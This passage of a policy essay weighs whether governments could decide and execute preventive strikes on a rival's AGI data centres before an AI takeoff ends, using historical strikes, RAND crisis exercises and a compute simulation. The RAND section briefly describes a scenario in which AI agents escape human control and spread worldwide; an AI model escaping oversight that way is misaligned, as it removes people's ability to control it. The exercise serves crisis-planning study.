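Construction is much easier to see. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes plans for enormous AI campuses with their own power supplies, some of which would draw several gigawatts. CNAS recommends that the United States track the resources going into AGI as well as what the leading models can do. By counting data centres and chips, governments can estimate roughly how much computing power a country will have in a year or two, and they could start debating earlier as a result. They would still not know how close a project is to the point where force becomes useless.

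### What players asked for in RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might handle this kind of uncertainty. Its Day After AGI exercises imitate the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation required, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again.

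Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario most relevant to a preventive strike. As *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

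Participants needed to know whether to believe either claim. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country with AGI would keep its lead, because this determined how much risk they would accept in relations with China. Those who expected a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about AI's threat to humanity and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

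People who had heard the same briefing could not agree on how much time they had, because their estimates depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Israel's ministers also argued about timing in 2007, but they agreed on which event they had to act before.

In Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents have escaped human control and are spreading around the world. Participants wanted to know who had carried out the attack before choosing a response. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to forestall further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If the cause was runaway AI, they would have needed China's help at once, which was incompatible with the first response.

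When they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

The exercises cannot show how long a real committee would take to decide, because the format limits the discussion to two hours. Smith and colleagues list 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of what questions a committee would ask than of what it would decide. A government could settle some of those questions early, including what it means by AGI and who would check a company's claims.

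### Stokes's proposal to study strikes on China

Stokes wants the United States to start preparing now. The CNAS report recommends that officials rehearse the decision, to find out when and how the United States could intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and force. Stokes thinks that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the US government should consider striking the data centres involved, even before China had AGI.

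This is milder than some press coverage suggested. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, introduced the idea as bombing Chinese data centres "to smithereens". Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

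At an online event after the report came out, Stokes said that defence and intelligence agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This could save more time than choosing weapons in advance. In 2007 Bush and Olmert had the same photographs but disagreed about what they had to prove before attacking. A government that had already decided what it had to prove could use its time in a crisis to check whether the evidence was sufficient.

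William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objects that a strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He says that attacking data centres because of how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness". This is a strong argument against ordering a strike but a weaker one against studying it, since a study might show that no strike was worth the risk. But planning is also dangerous, because China might hide or protect its data centres sooner if it learned of the plans.

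Stokes describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is gaining importance but might never become the main goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and he does not assume that China is racing to build it. He also doubts that reaching AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The United States would therefore be planning for an unlikely case, which is normal for a contingency plan. The gap in intelligence-gathering may be harder to fix, because Stokes says it has been decades since American spy agencies were organised to collect technological secrets.

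### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, within two weeks of the American and Israeli attack, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Its Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. Ten days after the first attack, an Iranian news agency also threatened other big technology companies, calling their data centres in the region "enemy technology infrastructure".

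Nobody has publicly established that the Guards were right. Just Security found no public reports that any country in the war had used data centres in the Gulf to store data or run AI. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep the government's data in the United States or on military premises, so using Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special permission. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's AI during the war, which presumably depended on Amazon data centres somewhere.

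Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that an enemy may lawfully attack a data centre used "solely or primarily" for military purposes. A commercial AI project would not easily meet that test, even if its results might one day have military uses.

The attacks show that a government at war may be willing to bomb commercial data centres. They are a poor guide to a preventive strike, because Iran was already fighting, hit sites in two small countries without nuclear weapons, and was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. Iran could find the buildings but may not have known what was running inside them, and planners of a preventive strike could have the same problem.

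### How much delay a strike might buy

A plan is worth keeping only if the strike would achieve enough. Researchers have tried to estimate this with a simulation that combines forecasts of American and Chinese computing capacity with the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. The simulation first estimates when each country would reach a SAR and superintelligence. It then removes some of a country's computing capacity and measures the resulting delay.

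The results suggest that attacks on computing capacity would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years but not prevent it. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. A single attack on existing data centres had very little effect, even if it destroyed most of a country's capacity, because each year's new construction adds more than the year before. A government could take over the surviving computers and give them to its leading company. In the simulation, this nearly cancelled the effect of a much larger attack. After a smaller one, it could leave the company with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

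These estimates assume that the country under attack keeps building as fast as it had planned. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or cover new data centres after the first ones were bombed, which would lengthen the delay unless the government stepped in. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project's model did not predict how fast Anthropic's research would accelerate in 2026. If software is improving faster than the simulation assumes, losing computers might cause a shorter delay.

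A delay of a year or more could still be valuable. It would lengthen C in the inequality, as Israel's sabotage did at Osirak, and leave time to negotiate or to work on AI safety. But the attack would convince the rival that it was in danger. The rival would probably move its project into protected sites and give the armed forces a larger role, so the extra time might be more dangerous than the time before the strike.

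The scale of the attack makes it harder to keep a plan ready. In the simulation, causing a delay of several years required destroying dozens of sites. That is fewer than the hundreds that RAND's critics of MAIM had in mind, but far more than the single reactors Israel bombed in 1981 and 2007. Planning such an attack on a nuclear power would mean planning a major war. The forces would probably need weeks to assemble, as they did before the attack on Iran in February 2026, and the rival would see the buildup.

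The plan would also go out of date quickly. If a country doubled its computing capacity in a year, a plan last revised at the start of that year would miss half of it.

An early strike would cause the longest delay, because the rival would have less capacity and depend more on what it had yet to build. But leaders would then have the least evidence that the project was dangerous. Covert sabotage might be easier to approve at that stage, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the delay it would cause.

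## The two sets of times side by side

A strike that would delay a rival's AI project by a year or more is useful only if it happens before the takeoff is over. The four strikes in the table took between nine days and just over seven months, while most forecasts of a takeoff range from several months to several years. These ranges overlap, so whether a government would have time to strike depends on which strike and which takeoff one compares.

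| Strike | Where the count starts | Decision time | Execution time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, June 1981 | The cabinet approves a strike in principle | About seven months | Two days | Just over seven months |
| Israel on al-Kibar, September 2007 | The Mossad shows Olmert its proof | 181 days | A few hours | 182 days |
| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran | Just under eight days | About 26 hours | Nine days |
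| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Netanyahu asks Trump to approve an Israeli attack | About two months | About ten hours | About two months |

Execution time hardly matters at this scale. Even the two days at Osirak would use up only a fifteenth of a one-month takeoff.

The decision times are hard to compare because they start from different events. Decision time should start when the leader learns of the threat, but only the count for al-Kibar does. Begin's cabinet voted nearly five years after France and Iraq signed the Osirak deal, which Israel already knew about, and both American counts start with an Israeli action. The Associated Press's account of Trump's 2025 decision, carried as ABC Columbia's *11 days in June* (2025), instead starts on 11 June, when the families of American troops began leaving the Middle East.

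Whether a strike would fit inside a takeoff can depend on when the count starts. The Osirak raid came five years and seven months after the contract with France, which is too long for even a three-year takeoff. But it came only two weeks after the last reports that the reactor was about to start, which would fit inside a one-month takeoff.

### Which strikes would have come in time

A strike comes in time if

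W + D + E < C,

where W, D and E are the warning delay, decision time and execution time, and C is taken here as the length of the takeoff. The real deadline could come before or after the takeoff ends.

If a government noticed a takeoff after one month and then took as long as Israel did to strike al-Kibar, its strike would come about seven months after the takeoff began. That would be a month too late in a six-month takeoff, but five months before the end of a twelve-month one. The next table repeats this calculation for all four strikes.

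| Length of takeoff | No warning delay | One month's delay | Three months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | June 2025 | None | None |
| Six months | June 2025 and February 2026; al-Kibar too close to call | June 2025 and February 2026 | June 2025 and February 2026 |
| Twelve months | All four | All four | All four |
| Thirty-six months | All four | All four | All four |

A one-month takeoff leaves enough time only for a government that notices at once and moves as fast as Trump did in 2025. A six-month takeoff leaves enough time for the attacks that the United States took part in, but not for Israel's two raids. A twelve-month takeoff leaves enough time for even the slowest case, since Osirak's seven months and a three-month delay add up to just over ten.

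In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 70% chance that a takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, would last a year or more. On those odds, a government that moved as fast as in any of these four strikes would probably be in time. But the warning may take longer to arrive than the three months assumed here.

When Israel got proof of Syria's reactor, about nine-tenths of the time from the start of construction to the expected start-up had passed. A government that got proof at the same point in a twelve-month takeoff would have about five weeks left, enough only for a decision as quick as Trump's in 2025. In a three-year takeoff it would have about three and a half months, which is enough for either attack on Iran but not for either of Israel's reactor raids.

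### Leaders use the time they have

The two slowest cases may be weak evidence of how fast a government can decide, because in both the deadline for striking determined how long Israel took. Time reports that Israeli ministers were meeting before the cabinet's October 1980 vote partly because of intelligence that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. Both raids came shortly before Israel expected the target reactor to start.

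At Osirak, Israel used an estimated 70% to 90% of the time between the cabinet vote and the reactor's expected start-up. For al-Kibar, the estimate is at least 60% of the time available after Israel got proof, and possibly nearly all of it, depending on when Syria would have loaded the fuel.

The deadline also helped settle arguments. Doran writes that "the tyranny of the clock" helped Olmert against Barak, because almost everyone agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor before it started working. Barak could argue for waiting in August, but that became harder each week. If the reactor had been due to start in June, the same ministers might have made the same decision in May.

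Call N the shortest time in which a government could have decided. A strike that happened shows only that

N ≤ D,

and the gap between the two may be large. Makovsky counts about half a dozen meetings of Israel's security cabinet on al-Kibar, spread over five weeks, so the ministers' formal debate filled less than a fifth of the 182 days. Israel could probably have struck al-Kibar within about two months of getting proof, and Osirak within weeks of the cabinet's vote.

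These shorter times change the results in the middle of the table. With a three-month warning delay, the two-month response to al-Kibar would take five months in all and fit inside a six-month takeoff. The response to Osirak would fit too. In a one-month takeoff, a government that needed a month to notice it would still have no time left to act.

In February 2026 a deadline sped up the decision to go to war with Iran, though this one had nothing to do with a reactor. Sources in Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* said that Trump gave the order partly because of a call from Netanyahu and intelligence that a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader was about to pass. The government saved time by skipping some preparations. An official told Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) that it had not properly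 made the public case for war because "the opportunity came on us so fast". When Iran fired back across the Gulf, many American citizens were stranded, and the State Department had to improvise an evacuation.

Trump could skip those steps against Iran at tolerable risk, but a president who skipped the equivalent steps in a confrontation with China would leave far more people exposed. Haste could also lead to a worse decision. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers would be especially likely to miscalculate if they had little time and had to cope with huge streams of AI-generated data.

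The idea that governments speed up when they must has another weakness. A government that has missed its deadline has little reason to bomb, so a list of preventive strikes will include almost none that came too late. Israel met its deadlines in 1981 and 2007, but the list doesn't show how many governments missed theirs while still arguing. Ariel Levite, a nuclear policy specialist, told Makovsky that American policy towards North Korea and Pakistan was "too early, too early—oops—too late".

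Leaders also have to know about a deadline before they will hurry to meet it. An AI project has no visible start-up date, so a government might keep deliberating at its usual pace during the months when it most needed to hurry.

### What the four strikes leave out

The table leaves out strikes that governments considered but never ordered, because they have no decision time. According to Fuhrmann, governments attacked three countries' nuclear programmes in the years up to 2000, and seriously considered attacking six other programmes but did not.

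This matters because

chance of a strike in time = chance of a strike × chance that it is in time if it happens.

The table is evidence only for the last term. If governments went ahead with a strike in three cases out of nine, they would stop a rival only a third of the time, even if they could always act fast enough. The true figure for a peacetime strike is probably lower, since Germany's and Iran's programmes came under attack only during wars that had already begun. Leaving out the abandoned strikes therefore makes governments look more likely to act in time than they are.

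The February 2026 attack on Iran nearly became one of the abandoned cases. On 14 January Trump's top security advisers expected him to order strikes at any moment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He held back partly because other countries urged him to and partly because ships and troops had moved to the Caribbean, near Venezuela, whose president American forces had just captured. The case counts as a decision of about two months only because he later returned to the idea.

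Four cases would be a small sample even if they were typical. Suppose their times were independent draws from a single distribution. The chance that the next strike would take longer than all of them would then be

1/(4 + 1) = 20%,

and there would be another 20% chance that it would be quicker than all of them. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases are not independent. Trump ordered both American attacks, on the same country, and Israel pressed him to act both times. Adding Israel's own attack of June 2025, which came about seven months after Netanyahu ordered preparations, would give a fifth case but no new government. None of the cases involves China, whose leaders might decide much faster or much more slowly. The small sample does not push the estimate in either direction, but it makes any conclusion about a six-month takeoff fragile.

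The most serious gap is that no target belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz called preventive strikes on such states "hard to imagine". Fuhrmann disagrees, noting that governments have sometimes considered them, but his examples mostly support Waltz on what governments actually do. For instance, after the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest.

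Leaders would take longer to decide to strike a nuclear-armed country, if they did so at all. In a briefing published by Iran Watch as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Caine said that American forces spent 30 days moving into position before the 2026 war, and that some of the planning had taken years. The forces moved partly to protect themselves from an enemy that had only conventional missiles. Protecting cities from nuclear retaliation would take far longer than a month and could never be complete.

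Having many targets would also slow a strike. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would set the whole programme back, so Israel needed only a small raid. An AI project that a government could stop by wrecking one data centre would resemble those cases, while a project spread over dozens of sites would be more like the 2026 war, with a nuclear power as the opponent.

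Given the argument about deadlines, governments can probably decide faster than they did in 1981 and 2007, but these gaps mean they are less likely to decide to strike at all than a list of strikes implies. They are much less likely still if the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Which change would help most

In the inequality, cutting a month from the warning delay has the same effect as cutting a month from the decision or adding a month to the takeoff, but the three changes differ in how many months they can supply. In a hard but plausible case, the takeoff lasts six months, the government needs three months to notice it, and its leaders then take six more months to act, as Israel's did over al-Kibar. The strike lands nine months after the takeoff begins, which is three months too late.

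| Single change | Total time | Length of takeoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nine months | Six months | Three months late |
| Immediate warning | Six months | Six months | Too close to call |
| Prior planning cuts the decision to two months | Five months | Six months | One month to spare |
| The takeoff lasts twice as long | Nine months | Twelve months | Three months to spare |

A longer takeoff would help a potential attacker most, but the attacker cannot control its length. The attacker can try to slow the rival through covert sabotage, but nobody has shown that this could delay an AI project by the six months needed here.

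Of the two changes a government can make on its own, prior planning helps more in this example. It can save four months, while perfect warning saves three. The four months are an estimate of the time Israel would have saved, with the same aircraft and pilots, by deciding beforehand whether to wait for an ally and what sort of raid it would accept.

In July 2026 American forces acted almost as fast as preparation allows. Every afternoon for about two weeks, Trump approved plans for strikes on Iran and the forces carried them out within hours, according to Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026). These were limited attacks in a war already under way, so they are a poor guide to a first strike. They also needed Trump's approval each day, and they stopped when he ordered the forces not to strike one Friday, though the forces could have resumed at short notice.

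Planning ahead helps little if the warning comes very late. If a takeoff lasts one month and the government needs a month to notice it, no plan can help. The same is true of a longer takeoff if the government misses nearly all of it, as Israel nearly did with al-Kibar. In general, a government gains most by shortening the longer of its warning delay and its decision time. Past strikes give a rough idea of decision times, but nobody knows how long a government would take to recognise an AI takeoff.

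A government could recognise a takeoff sooner, and decide faster what to do about it, if it agreed in advance which evidence would convince it. Israel's intelligence agencies argued for months over what al-Kibar was. In June 2007, three months after the Mossad's photographs had settled the question, Israel still sent soldiers to within a mile of the building to take more photographs and soil samples. Soil samples can't show what an AI can do, so a government would have to agree on other evidence, such as test results or stolen documents.
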